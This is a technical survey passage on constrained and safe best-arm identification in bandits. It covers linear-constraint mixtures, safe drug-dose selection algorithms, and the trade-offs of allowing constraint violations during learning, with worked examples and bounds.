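Sometimes the learner must recommend a mixture, such as a meal plan that combines several dishes. Carlsson, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study a multi-armed bandit in which the answer is a list π of shares, one share πₐ for each arm. The shares add up to 1 and must satisfy linear limits, such as π₁ + π₂ ≤ 0.5. The learner knows these limits and has to learn only about the rewards.

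With known rewards, finding the best mixture π⋆ would be a linear program, whose solution is a corner of the set of allowed mixtures. To confirm the right corner, the learner only has to show that every neighbouring corner π′ has less reward. If w gives the share of pulls that goes to each arm and the noise is normal with variance σ², the difficulty of the problem is the number T defined by

1/T = max_w min_{π′} (θᵀ(π⋆ − π′))² / (2σ² Σₐ (π⋆ₐ − π′ₐ)²/wₐ).

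Every algorithm that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least T·(1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ) pulls on average. T is large if some neighbouring corner has nearly the same reward but consists of quite different arms.

The limits can make the problem harder or easier. Two of the five-armed problems that Carlsson and colleagues test have the limits π₁ + π₂ ≤ 0.5 and π₃ + π₄ ≤ 0.5. With σ = 1, the formula gives:

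| Rewards of the five arms | Best mixture | T without the limits | T with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | Half arm 1, half arm 5 | At most 72 | At least 800 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.95, 0.8 | Half arm 1, half arm 4 | At least 3,200 | At most 600 |

In the first problem, the best single arm, arm 1, is easy to identify. The limits force the learner to mix it with a second arm, and the best choice, arm 5, is only 0.1 better than arms 3 and 4. In the second problem, the learner no longer needs to tell apart arms 1 and 4, which differ by only 0.05, because both belong in the mixture.

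Carlsson and colleagues give two algorithms. Constrained Track-and-Stop recomputes the best w from the current estimates before every pull, then pulls the arm that is furthest behind its planned share. Constrained Game Explorer updates w gradually against the neighbouring corner that is currently hardest to rule out, which avoids solving for the best w from scratch each time. For both algorithms, the number of pulls matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero.

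Both algorithms can explore under either of two rules. Under the end-of-time rule, the limits apply only to the recommended mixture, and the learner may pull any arm any number of times. Under the anytime rule, the probabilities with which the learner chooses arms must also satisfy the limits. The anytime rule is the same kind of relaxation as Pacchiano and colleagues' constraint on average cost, so individual pulls may still break the limits.

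The main experiment has eight arms with rewards 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −3, and the limit 7π₁ + 7π₂ + π₃ ≤ 0.5. Arm 1 uses up the limit so quickly that the best mixture leaves it out and splits equally between arms 3 and 4, for a reward of 0.15. One neighbouring corner mixes 7% of arm 1 with 93% of arm 4, for a reward of 0.07. For δ = 0.1, ruling out that corner alone takes at least 570 pulls on average under the end-of-time rule. The ideal plan would put 7% of the pulls on arm 1 and 50% on arm 3, and together they would use twice the limit. The anytime rule forbids this plan, which raises the minimum to about 710.

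Carlsson and colleagues also ran a learner that plans its pulls to find the best single arm and adjusts the plan to the limits only when necessary. It did worse than the other algorithms, and under the end-of-time rule it did even worse than pulling all arms equally often. This is probably because it concentrates on separating arms 1 and 2, neither of which belongs in the answer.

In a semi-synthetic test, the learner had to recommend a mixture of 12 films with at most 30% action, at least 30% drama and at least 30% family films. The genres came from a film database and the ratings from a simulated population of 600 users. Both algorithms beat equal sampling, and the differences were larger under the end-of-time rule, which gives the learner more freedom to choose informative pulls.

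### Mixtures under unknown limits

*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2026), the published version of a 2024 paper mentioned earlier, treats the constraints as unknown too. Each pull returns a noisy reward and a noisy measurement of how much the arm contributes to each constraint. The learner seeks a mixture of arms that satisfies the constraints and has a reward within r of the best.

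Their introductory example shows why small errors matter. Three arms have rewards 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the best mixture is arm 1 alone, which meets one constraint exactly. Changing that constraint by 0.005 alters the best mixture and raises the required number of pulls by tens of thousands. With the tolerance r, the learner does not have to resolve such small differences in reward.

At each step the learner keeps every mixture that at least one plausible version of the constraints would allow. With high probability, this optimistic set contains all the truly allowed mixtures, and it shrinks towards them as data accumulate. To plan its pulls, the learner uses a Lagrangian, which replaces the uncertain constraints with adjustable penalties for breaking them. LATS and LAGEX apply this approach to the two algorithms for known constraints.

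As δ goes to zero, LAGEX needs at most about T·log(1/δ) pulls, the same leading term as with known constraints. Not knowing the constraints adds only terms that grow more slowly. The bound for LATS is larger by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the largest slack of any constraint at the best mixture divided by the smallest. Taken literally, this factor is infinite when the best mixture meets a constraint with zero slack, as in the introductory example, so the bound then gives no information.

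Das and Basu state that the recommended mixture satisfies the true constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. But the learner picks it from the optimistic set, which may contain mixtures that slightly violate the true constraints. A user who needs strict safety could instead choose among the mixtures that satisfy every plausible version of the constraints, and accept some loss of reward.

In the main experiments, with seven arms and 500 runs per problem, LAGEX needed the fewest pulls of the algorithms that had to learn the constraints. On the problem that the constraints made harder, it needed only slightly more pulls than a version that knew them, but on the easier problem it needed clearly more. LAGEX also did best on the 12 films, where LATS was no better than equal sampling.

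The learner may break the constraints while exploring. Das and Basu counted how often the planned shares did so in simulations. LAGEX had the fewest violations overall, and its advantage was especially clear on the films. But Das and Basu's bound on the total violation grows in proportion to the number of pulls, so it does not guarantee that violations become rarer as the learner gains experience.

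## Identifying the best arm while every pull stays safe

The identification algorithms in the previous two sections pull whichever arm is most informative, even if it is unsafe. If every pull must be safe, the learner can pull only arms it has certified as safe, and it must keep certifying new ones while it compares rewards. Wang et al. and Shang et al. solve this problem for arms whose dose or strength the learner can adjust.

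### Choosing a drug and a dose

In the drug trial of Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier, there are d drugs. A dose a of drug i has mean effect aθᵢ and mean toxicity aφᵢ, and the learner observes a noisy reading of each. Both θᵢ and φᵢ are unknown and cannot be negative. The dose must lie between a starting dose that the learner knows to be safe and a maximum dose Mᵢ. The highest safe effect of drug i is

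θᵢ · min(c/φᵢ, Mᵢ),

and the learner has to return the drug for which this is greatest. The gap Δᵢ is the difference between the best drug's highest safe effect and that of drug i.

The arm for dose a of drug i is the vector with a in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each drug's arms therefore form a segment that begins at a safe dose, so the learner can approach an untested dose gradually, as it can in a star-convex set. The segments are orthogonal, so pulls of one drug give no information about the others, and the learner therefore needs a safe starting dose for every drug.

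### SafeBAI-Linear: raising the dose while eliminating drugs

SafeBAI-Linear works in epochs. In epoch ℓ, the learner aims for a precision of ε = 2⁻ˡ, where the exponent is the epoch number, and takes four steps:

1. It pulls each remaining drug 2σ² log(8dℓ²/δ)/ε² times at the drug's current certified dose a, where σ² bounds the noise variance.
2. It averages the readings and divides by a to estimate θᵢ and φᵢ. Each estimate has a half-width of ε/a.
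3. It raises the certified dose to c/(φ̂ᵢ + ε/a), or to Mᵢ if that is lower.
4. It eliminates every drug whose highest plausible safe effect is below the guaranteed effect of another drug.

If the interval holds, φᵢ is at most φ̂ᵢ + ε/a, so the new dose in step 3 is safe. Step 4 also needs an upper bound on the largest safe dose, which is the lower of c/(φ̂ᵢ − ε/a) and Mᵢ. Multiplying this bound by the upper bound on θᵢ gives the highest plausible safe effect, and multiplying the certified dose by the lower bound on θᵢ gives the guaranteed effect.

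Within an epoch, the learner keeps each drug's dose fixed and uses only new data, so the narrower intervals for fixed plans apply. The same intervals establish that every pull is safe and that the returned drug is the best, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

We can apply this to the two drugs from the earlier example. Drug A has effect 2 and toxicity 1 per unit, and drug B has effect 3 and toxicity 3 per unit. Under a toxicity limit of 1, the highest safe effect is 2 for drug A and 1 for drug B. Both drugs start at a dose of 0.1 and have a maximum dose of 1.5, with σ² = 1 and δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every estimate equals the true value.

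| Epoch | Pulls of each drug | New certified dose of A | New certified dose of B | Guaranteed effect of A | Highest plausible safe effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 229 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 4,373 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.77 | 1.16 |

After epoch 4, B's highest plausible safe effect is below A's guaranteed effect, so the learner eliminates B and returns A after 11,338 pulls, without having found the exact safety limit of either drug. This saves pulls when a drug is clearly worse, because the learner can drop it long before reaching its highest safe dose.

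### What locating the safety limit costs

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for the case in which the doses have no maximum and the noise is normal with variance 1. The expected number of pulls is at least

(2/3) log(1/(2.4δ)) · Σᵢ (1 + (θ⋆/φ⋆)² + (θᵢ/φᵢ)²)/Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over all drugs except the best one, and θ⋆ and φ⋆ belong to the best drug. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, the numerator would be just 1. The other two terms are the cost of learning where the safety limit lies.

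These terms come from the ways drug B could turn out to be the best. Its effect per unit might be 6 instead of 3, which would raise the mean effect by 1 at its highest safe dose, a third of a unit. Or its toxicity per unit might be 1.5 instead of 3, which would make B safe up to two thirds of a unit, where its effect would be 2, the same as A's. At a third of a unit, this change would lower the mean toxicity by only 0.5, so ruling it out takes four times as many pulls as ruling out the change in effect. This is why (θ⋆/φ⋆)² is 4 in the formula. A larger change in B's toxicity gives the last term, which is 1, so the numerator is 6.

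The lower bound applies even to a learner that may pull any safe dose from the start. This learner does not know that the permitted doses are exactly the safe ones, because knowing that would let it infer the safety limit from the highest permitted dose. SafeBAI-Linear faces a harder problem because it must certify each dose as safe before using it. Yet if every maximum dose is unsafe, its bound on the number of pulls has the same leading term as the lower bound, up to constants and logarithms. Certifying doses adds only terms that do not grow as the gaps shrink.

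The two-drug example shows the same pattern. If the learner could pull both drugs at their highest safe doses from the start, with the same epochs and elimination rule, it would stop after three epochs and 2,592 pulls. Starting at a dose of 0.1 therefore makes the trial about 4.4 times as long. If B instead has an effect of 5.4 per unit, its highest safe effect is 1.8 and the gap is only 0.2. Both learners then stop after five epochs and 48,150 pulls, because the certified doses are already close to the limit by the time the learner needs high precision.

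However, the constants are large. The lower bound is about 8 pulls for the original example and 291 for the harder one, so "matching" describes how the number of pulls grows but gives little indication of its size.

A low starting dose causes only a modest delay. While the dose is far below the limit, epoch ℓ multiplies it by about c·2ˡ, so the growth factor doubles each epoch. If drug A started at 0.001 instead of 0.1, its certified dose would reach 0.94 after five epochs instead of 0.92 after four. The fifth epoch still takes about four times as many pulls as the fourth.

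A low toxicity limit has a much larger effect on the guarantee, which contains a term of order 1/c⁸. That term is 256 for c = 0.5 and 100 million for c = 0.1. It counts as lower-order because it does not depend on the gaps, but it can dominate the bound unless the gaps are extremely small.

If a drug's maximum dose is safe, the bound gains another term for certifying that dose:

(Mᵢφᵢ/c)²/(c − Mᵢφᵢ)².

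With c = 1 and a toxicity of 0.95 at the maximum dose, this term equals 361. The learner may be able to eliminate the drug before certifying its maximum dose, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the term may overstate how many pulls are needed. Their lower bound does not cover this case.

### Why a nonlinear response needs a small overshoot

Real drug responses are rarely proportional to the dose. SafeBAI-Monotonic assumes only that, as the dose increases, the effect fᵢ(a) never falls and the toxicity gᵢ(a) always rises, but no faster than a known limit. Wang and colleagues set this limit to 1 per unit of dose.

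This last assumption lets the learner raise the dose safely, much as SafeOpt certifies an arm from its neighbours. If the estimated toxicity at dose a is ĝ with precision ε, the next dose is

a + (c − ĝ − ε).

For example, let c = 0.5, ĝ = 0.2 and ε = 0.0625. The true toxicity is at most 0.2625, so the learner raises the dose by 0.2375, which keeps the new toxicity at or below 0.5. The learner continues at the same precision until the estimated toxicity is within 2ε of the limit, then starts a more precise epoch.

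The learner also has to show that the other drugs are worse, and testing safe doses is not always enough. Suppose a drug has little effect at a dose whose toxicity is 0.49. Its toxicity curve may be so flat that the drug stays safe up to five times that dose, where the effect could be much greater. In the linear model, the learner can calculate the effect at the safety limit from its estimates at lower doses. If it doesn't know the curves' shape, it has to test a dose at or above the limit. The effect at that dose is an upper bound on the drug's highest safe effect, because the effect never falls as the dose rises.

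Wang and colleagues therefore allow the learner to pull doses with toxicity up to c + ε_safe, for a user-chosen ε_safe. For each drug, the learner maintains a second dose, which it raises in the same cautious way but towards the higher limit. It can eliminate a drug only after finding a dose whose toxicity is certainly at or above c. Once it finds one, it moves back towards the certified safe dose by repeatedly halving the gap, which brings the upper bound on the drug's safe effect closer to the true value.

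The guarantee that every pull is "safe" therefore allows this overshoot. As with BESIDE, a user with a strict limit can lower the threshold, here to c − ε_safe, but the algorithm then compares the drugs at this lower toxicity, where a different drug may be best.

A smaller overshoot also takes more pulls. If toxicity rises by at least 1/L per unit of dose near the limit, and aᵢ is the highest safe dose of drug i, the leading term of the bound is

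Σᵢ (1 + L³ + (1 + L)aᵢ²/ε_safe²)/Δᵢ²,

up to constants and logarithms. For L = 2 and aᵢ = 1, the numerator is 309 if ε_safe = 0.1 and 1,209 if ε_safe = 0.05. Halving the permitted overshoot thus makes the bound almost four times as large. The learner does not need to know L to run the algorithm.

### Experiments with the dose algorithms

Wang and colleagues compared SafeBAI-Linear with SafeOpt and Safe-LTS on problems with 5, 10 and 20 drugs. The toxicity limit was 1, the noise variance 0.5 and the starting dose 0.1. The highest safe effect was 1 for the best drug, 0.6 for the second and 0.2 for all the others. All three algorithms found the best drug in every run without pulling an unsafe dose, but SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer pulls. Its number of pulls grew in proportion to the number of drugs, as the lower bound does, because each additional weak drug adds the same amount to the bound.

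The other algorithms probably wasted time searching for the highest safe dose of drugs that could not be best. They were also at a disadvantage in the comparison because Safe-LTS minimises regret and SafeOpt has no rule for stopping once it has identified the best arm. Wang and colleagues had to add stopping rules to both.

In the second experiment, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed roughly half as many drug evaluations as SafeOpt with 3, 5, 10 and 20 drugs, averaged over 20 trials. Effect and toxicity followed logistic curves,

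fᵢ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵢa)) and gᵢ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−φᵢa)),

with θ₁ = 0.01 for the best drug, θᵢ = 10 for the others and φᵢ = 1 for all. The toxicity limit was 0.3 and the noise variance 0.1. Doses ran from −3 to −0.5, so they are positions on a shifted scale and not literal amounts.

At the highest safe dose, about −0.85, the best drug has an effect of 0.498 and the others have almost none. Because this gap is so large, the experiment does not show whether the saving would be similar for drugs that are harder to tell apart. However, the other drugs have much steeper curves and would reach an effect of 0.5 at dose 0, where the toxicity is also 0.5. A learner that knows only that the effect never falls as the dose rises cannot rule them out by testing only low doses.

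All runs again found the best drug, and Wang and colleagues report no unsafe pulls. They must be counting the permitted overshoot as safe, because SafeBAI-Monotonic cannot eliminate a drug without testing a dose at or above the limit. With a maximum dose of −0.5, the toxicity could not exceed 0.38.

Both algorithms ran with simplified confidence intervals. SafeOpt used a constant multiplier of 3, and SafeBAI-Monotonic left out a factor that grows with the number of dose tests. The proofs therefore do not fully cover the versions tested. SafeOpt also became slow beyond about 5,000 pulls, because it has to update its Gaussian process after every pull.

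### Safe-LinGapE: arms that share information

Shang and colleagues return to the general linear bandit, whose arms need not be orthogonal. The learner can pull any arm x at a strength s between 0 and 1, which gives mean reward sθᵀx and mean cost sφᵀx. In the earlier telecom example, the strength is the power level. The action set consists of line segments from the origin, so it is star-convex. The learner observes both reward and cost and knows one strength s₀ at which every arm is safe.

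Safe-LinGapE adapts LinGapE, an algorithm that Xu, Honda and Sugiyama published in 2018 for identification without a safety constraint. It has two phases. In the first, called forced exploration, the learner draws arms at random and pulls them all at strength s₀. It then calculates a certified strength for each arm,

s = c/(φ̂ᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)),

or 1 if the upper bound on the arm's full-strength cost is already at most c.

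In the second phase, the learner treats each arm at its certified strength as an ordinary arm. Before every pull, it finds the arm with the highest estimated reward and the arm that could exceed it by the most. It then pulls whichever arm most reduces the uncertainty about the difference between these two, even if that is a third arm. The learner stops when no other arm could be better than the one with the highest estimated reward by more than ε, and returns that arm.

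The learner always uses the highest certified strength because lower strengths give less information. In the analysis, these strengths stay fixed after the first phase. Shang and colleagues also suggest updating them as new data arrive, which may shorten the run, but their proof does not cover this.

### The extra term from forced exploration

Fixed strengths create a source of error that more pulls in the second phase cannot remove. Let s⋆ be the highest safe strength of the best arm, r⋆ its reward at that strength, and s its certified strength. The reward of the returned arm is then lower than r⋆ by at most

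(1 − s/s⋆)r⋆ + ε.

If the best arm is safe up to strength 0.8 but the learner has certified it only up to 0.72, the learner may lose 10% of the available reward in addition to ε.

To keep the total loss within ε, the learner can allow ε/2 for each source of error. The second phase then has to work with a tolerance of ε/2, and the first phase has to be long enough to bring s close to s⋆. Let k = φᵀx⋆ be the cost of the best arm at full strength and w the half-width of its interval. If the interval holds and s⋆ is below 1, then s/s⋆ is at least k/(k + 2w), by the same reasoning as in the shrinking argument. The required number of forced pulls is therefore

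T_FE = 4β²‖x⋆‖²/(λ₋k²) · (2r⋆/ε − 1)²,

where λ₋ is approximately the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the forced pulls. The formula follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The theorem in the main text omits a square root over λ₋, which would make low starting strengths even more costly.

Suppose there are three orthogonal arms of length 1, with k = 1, r⋆ = 1 and β = 3.

| Starting strength s₀ | Tolerance ε | Forced pulls |
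|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 975,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 244,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 219,000 |

The information from a pull grows with the square of its strength, so doubling the starting strength cuts the first phase to a quarter of its length.

SafeBAI-Linear avoids such a term partly because it keeps raising its doses while it compares the drugs. It also has an easier task, since it returns only the name of the drug. Safe-LinGapE returns an arm at a particular strength, and that arm's reward can be close to r⋆ only if the learner has located the safety limit precisely.

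Shang and colleagues say that the lower bound for linear identification with a safety constraint is not known, so it is also unclear how much of their algorithm's extra term other safe algorithms could avoid.

### An experiment with the most informative arm restricted

Shang and colleagues tested Safe-LinGapE on a problem that is hard because the two best arms are almost identical. The arms are three basis vectors and a fourth vector, (cos 0.1, sin 0.1, 0), with θ = (2, 0, 0). The first arm has reward 2 and the fourth has reward 1.99. These two arms differ mainly in the second direction, so the second arm is the most useful to pull, although its reward is zero.

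The constraint restricts only the second arm. In the notation used here, φ = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.5, so that arm is safe only up to half strength, while the others are safe at full strength. The forced exploration lasted 800 pulls at strength 0.2. The noise had standard deviation 1 for rewards and 0.1 for costs, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Algorithm | Pulls before stopping | Unsafe pulls |
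|---|---|---|
| LinGapE | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254.2 | 0% |

Safe-LinGapE needed about 2.2 times as many pulls. Its pulls of the second arm were at most a quarter as informative because they were at no more than half strength. The percentage for LinGapE cannot include its 800 forced-exploration pulls, because about three quarters of them would have been of arms that are safe at full strength.

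In further tests, a longer first phase gave a better estimate of the second arm's safe strength. The number of pulls grew roughly linearly with the dimension for both algorithms.

The tolerance ε was 2(1 − cos 0.1), about 0.01, which equals the difference in reward between the first and fourth arms. Either arm was an acceptable answer, and the learner had to confirm only that its choice was at most ε worse than the best. The best arm also had zero cost, so its highest safe strength was 1. The experiment measures the effect of having to explore at reduced strength, but not the loss from underestimating the best arm's safety limit.

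## What violations during learning buy and what they cost

Allowing unsafe pulls during learning can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable, reduce the number of pulls, and remove the need for a safe starting arm. Only some of these benefits may apply to a given problem. The drawback is that unsafe pulls can make up most of the run.

### Problems that become solvable

In the earlier two-arm problem, no safe pull reveals anything about the untested arm x₁, so a learner that must be safe at every pull cannot solve it. A learner that may pull x₁ can simply measure its cost. Suppose it knows that this cost is at least 0.1 above or below the threshold. With noise R = 1, the average of n readings falls on the wrong side of c with probability at most exp(−n·0.1²/2). This is below 5% after

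n = 2 log(1/0.05)/0.1² ≈ 600 pulls.

A learner that isn't given the margin has a harder task, because it has to keep pulling an arm until its confidence interval excludes the threshold. If x₁ is unsafe by 0.1, the learner needs at least 424 pulls of x₁ on average, according to the lower bound of Lindner and colleagues, so a number on the order of 600 is realistic.

If x₁ is safe, none of the 600 pulls violates the constraint, and the learner certifies an arm that it could never have certified otherwise. If x₁ exceeds the threshold by 0.1, all 600 pulls are unsafe, and the total violation is 60.

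### Ten arms on a line

To compare speeds, Lindner and colleagues use a one-dimensional problem that a cautious method can also solve. Its ten arms are equally spaced between 0 and 1. Both θ and φ equal 1, so an arm at x has reward x and cost x, and the cost threshold is 0.25. The cautious method always pulls the certified arm with the highest reward, and another method always pulls the undecided arm with the highest reward. G-ACOL needed the fewest pulls, and the cautious method was particularly inefficient. The paper charts the pull counts without stating them, but a calculation explains most of the gap.

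In one dimension, pulling any arm measures the same number φ, and a pull of arm x adds x² to V. If the arms are 0, 1/9, …, 1, the best safe arm is 2/9, and one pull of arm 1 gives (9/2)² ≈ 20 times as much information as one pull of arm 2/9. If the arms are 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the best safe arm is 0.2, and the ratio is 25.

The second spacing seems more likely, because the cautious method could get stuck on an arm of length zero. That arm's cost is zero whatever φ is, so the method would certify it after the first pull and could then pull it forever without learning anything.

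The table gives calculated counts for the second spacing, with β fixed at 4 and every estimate equal to the true cost. To finish, a learner must certify arm 0.2 and rule out arm 0.3, which requires V = 576.

| Rule | Pulls | Unsafe pulls | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull arm 1 | 576 | 576 | 432 |
| Pull the longest undecided arm | 5,600 | 5,600 | 360 |
| Pull random arms until one is certified, then the longest certified arm | 32,900 | 15 | 6 |

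The cautious method spends about 24,900 pulls on arm 0.1 before it can certify arm 0.2, then another 8,000 on arm 0.2 before it can rule out arm 0.3. If it had known from the start that arm 0.2 was safe, it would have needed only 14,400 pulls. Staying on safe arms multiplies the number of pulls by 25, and having to certify them first multiplies it by another 2.3.

This method was not safe throughout, because it starts with random pulls. In the calculation, it makes about 19 of these, and eight of the ten arms are unsafe. The experiment therefore compares G-ACOL with a learner that is cautious after a short unsafe start.

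G-ACOL's advantage over the method that pulls the highest-reward undecided arm is harder to explain. In its pseudocode, G-ACOL pulls the undecided arm with the widest interval. On a line, the longest undecided arm has both the widest interval and the highest reward, so the two methods should make identical choices. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to G-ACOL choosing more informative arms. The version they tested may therefore also have pulled arms it had already ruled out, as in the first row of the table. Their text would allow this, since it describes G-ACOL as choosing the pull that most reduces uncertainty about the undecided arms.

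### Higher doses

The dose model of Wang and colleagues offers a similar gain, because the information from a pull grows with the square of the dose.

In the earlier example, drug A is safe up to one unit and drug B up to a third of a unit, and both have a maximum dose of 1.5 units. The table compares three ways to choose the doses. All three use the same epochs, the same elimination rule and exact estimates.

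| Doses | Pulls | Highest mean toxicity (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.1 and raise each dose as it is certified | 11,338 | Below 1 |
| Highest safe doses from the start | 2,592 | 1 |
| Maximum doses from the start | 552 | 4.5 |

Starting at the maximum doses takes about 2,000 fewer pulls than starting at the highest safe doses. But all 552 patients in the last row receive an unsafe dose, and half of them receive one with 4.5 times the permitted toxicity.

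The near-matching lower bound for safe identification applies only to learners that stay within the safe doses, so a learner that overdoses might need fewer tests. Doses have no maximum in that setting, so such a learner could test each drug once at 1,000 units and estimate its effect and toxicity per unit to within a few thousandths.

That saving depends entirely on the linear model. A real drug's effect may level off, so a reading at 1,000 units could be almost useless for estimating the effect of one unit. If the learner knows only that the effect never falls as the dose rises, such a reading may give only a very loose upper bound on the effect at the safety limit. Overdosing then loses most of its statistical advantage but is still harmful.

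### Learning without a safe starting arm

ACOL can start with any arm, unlike a learner that must be safe at every pull. For a new product with no established version to fall back on, this freedom may matter more than the number of pulls.

In the ten-arm calculation, about 15 unsafe pulls were enough to certify a first arm. The learner could then switch to an algorithm that is safe at every pull. A user who can accept a few violations, but not hundreds, might prefer this compromise.

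Finding a first safe arm takes few pulls in that problem because every pull gives information about the same number φ. Suppose instead that there are 100 unrelated arms, only one is safe, and every arm has a margin of 0.1. A learner that tests them in random order tries about 50 unsafe arms before it reaches the safe one. At 600 pulls per arm, that is about 30,000 unsafe pulls, and somewhat more if the learner has to keep the total probability of error across all the tests at 5%.

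### How many pulls are unsafe

ACOL chooses each pull only for the information it gives, which often leads it to unsafe arms. Any arm with more reward than x⋆, the best safe arm, must be unsafe. Once ACOL has dropped the arms with less reward, the arms still undecided are usually x⋆ and unsafe ones.

The eleven-arm test problem shows how this affects a complete run. Nine arms have cost 0. The other two point in the tenth direction, one with length and cost both 0.95 and the other with both 1.05. The threshold is 1. The table traces a run of ACOL with δ = 0.05, assuming exact estimates and ignoring the small adjustment for rounding.

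| Round | Pulls | Unsafe pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,685 | 268 |
| 2 | 1,252 | 1,252 |
| 3 | 5,421 | 5,421 |
| 4 | 22,860 | 22,860 |
| Total | 32,218 | 29,801 |

ACOL certifies the nine arms with cost 0 in the first round. After that, it pulls only the arm of length 1.05, because that arm is slightly more informative than the one of length 0.95. About 93% of all pulls are unsafe, compared with 77% in the earlier five-arm run.

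The learner could avoid most of these violations by pulling the shorter arm instead, which would take only (1.05/0.95)² ≈ 1.22 times as many pulls for the same precision. It doesn't know which of the two arms is safe until the last round, but it could prefer the one with the lower estimated cost. In the ten-arm problem, replacing arm 1 with the best safe arm would take 25 times as many pulls. ACOL doesn't weigh information against estimated cost, but an algorithm that did could switch arms in the first problem and keep pulling arm 1 in the second.

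The harm also depends on how far each pull exceeds the threshold. If an arm is unsafe by v, the simple test takes about 6/v² pulls for δ = 0.05, so the total violation is about 6/v.

| Excess v | Pulls to rule out the arm | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 600 |

The arms that exceed the threshold least require the largest number of unsafe pulls. Their small excess partly offsets the large number of pulls if harm is proportional to the excess, but not if every violation does the same harm.

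### When unsafe pulls are acceptable

A recommendation-only constraint makes sense if violations during learning do little harm and the constraint values measured during learning match those in deployment. Lindner and colleagues' car simulator meets the first condition much better than the second.

Safe and unsafe pulls in the simulator both take up only people's time, which is a reason to make fewer pulls but not to avoid unsafe ones in particular. If each judgement took ten seconds, the roughly 100,000 judgements that ACOL needed would take about 278 hours, and the roughly 1,000 that were enough with hand-set intervals would take under three.

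It is more doubtful that the simulator matches deployment. It treats the car as a moving point with constant friction, and the other car doesn't react to it. The controllers don't react to anything either, which works only because the simulator is deterministic. On a wet road, the earlier controller that leaves the street for three steps might stay off it for a fourth, which would raise its cost from 0.9 to 1.2, above the threshold of 1.

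More pulls cannot correct such an error, because they only narrow the interval around the simulated cost. If the user knows that the cost on the road exceeds the simulated cost by at most b, lowering the threshold to c − b restores the guarantee. With b = 0.3, the threshold becomes 0.7, and the controller with cost 0.9 no longer passes. The user has to get b from outside the simulator, for example from road tests of controllers already known to be safe.

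The two conditions can conflict. A closed test track would give more realistic costs than a simulator, but a crash there would damage a real car and might injure someone.

### Limiting the total violation

A user who can accept some violations can limit the total. Doubly optimistic methods do this by using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. In each round, the learner considers every arm whose lower bound on cost is at most c and pulls the one with the highest upper bound on reward.

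ROFUL, the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, selects an arm in the same way but then shortens it until it is certified as safe. A doubly optimistic learner pulls the arm at full length, so in the earlier example with c = 0.5 and a cost interval from 0.45 to 0.75, it may exceed the threshold by up to 0.25. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, a 2022 algorithm by Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama also uses an optimistic action set. It aims for a total violation that grows more slowly than T, without guaranteeing that every pull is safe.

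If the intervals hold, the lower bound on the cost of x⋆ never exceeds its true cost, which is within the threshold, so x⋆ is always among the candidates. The usual regret proof for linear bandits then applies without a widening factor, and the regret bound has no factor of 1/c. A pulled arm's lower cost bound is also within the threshold. If its cost interval has half-width w, its true cost is at most 2w above that lower bound, so the pull exceeds the threshold by at most 2w. The half-widths sum to order d√T, ignoring logarithms, so the regret and the total violation are both at most of this order.

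The argument uses neither a safe starting arm nor segments between arms, so it also covers the two-arm problem. In problem B, where x₁ has cost 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, a learner with β = 3 and exact estimates pulls x₁ about 100 times before ruling it out, for a total violation of 30. In problem A, where x₁ is safe, the learner never rules it out and keeps collecting its higher reward.

The second row of the ten-arm table follows the same rule with known rewards. Once the learner rules out arm 0.3, it pulls only arm 0.2, so the total violation stays at 360 however long the run continues. Growth of order √T is a concern mainly in continuous sets, which always contain unsafe arms even closer to the threshold.

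Gangrade and colleagues (2024) study a safe region that is an unknown polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each face is a separate unknown linear constraint, so a doubly optimistic learner keeps an arm only if it passes the optimistic test for every constraint. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* cites this work among studies in which rewards and constraints come from fixed distributions, and notes that regret and violation of order √T are attainable in that setting.

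A bound on total violation does not limit any single violation. A bound of order √T also allows more violation early in the run, when the intervals are wide, and half of the total can occur in the first quarter of the pulls. In a medical trial, the earliest patients would bear most of the risk.

### Constraints that change during learning

The methods above assume that an arm's mean cost stays the same. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* lets both rewards and costs change from round to round. It cites a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that if the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation growing more slowly than T.

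The bounds in the paper therefore depend on how much the constraints change. The corruption C is the total distance, over all rounds, between the actual mean costs and the fixed costs that fit them best. If one arm's mean cost is constant over a long run except for 200 rounds in which it is 0.5 higher, C is 100. Changes in the rewards do not count towards C.

The learner has K separate arms and chooses a probability distribution over them in each round. The total violation is calculated from the average cost under that distribution, not the cost of the arm drawn. As with OPLB, a learner can therefore pull unsafe arms many times and still have a total violation of zero. The paper measures violation this way because the best mixture may include an unsafe arm. If every unsafe pull counted, a learner that used this mixture from the start would still have a total violation that grew in proportion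 to T.

The bounds below leave out constants, logarithms, the number of arms and the slack.

| What the learner observes in each round | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and costs of all arms | √T + C | √T + C |
| Reward of the pulled arm, costs of all arms | √T + C | √T + C |
| Reward and costs of the pulled arm only | √T + C√T | √T + C |

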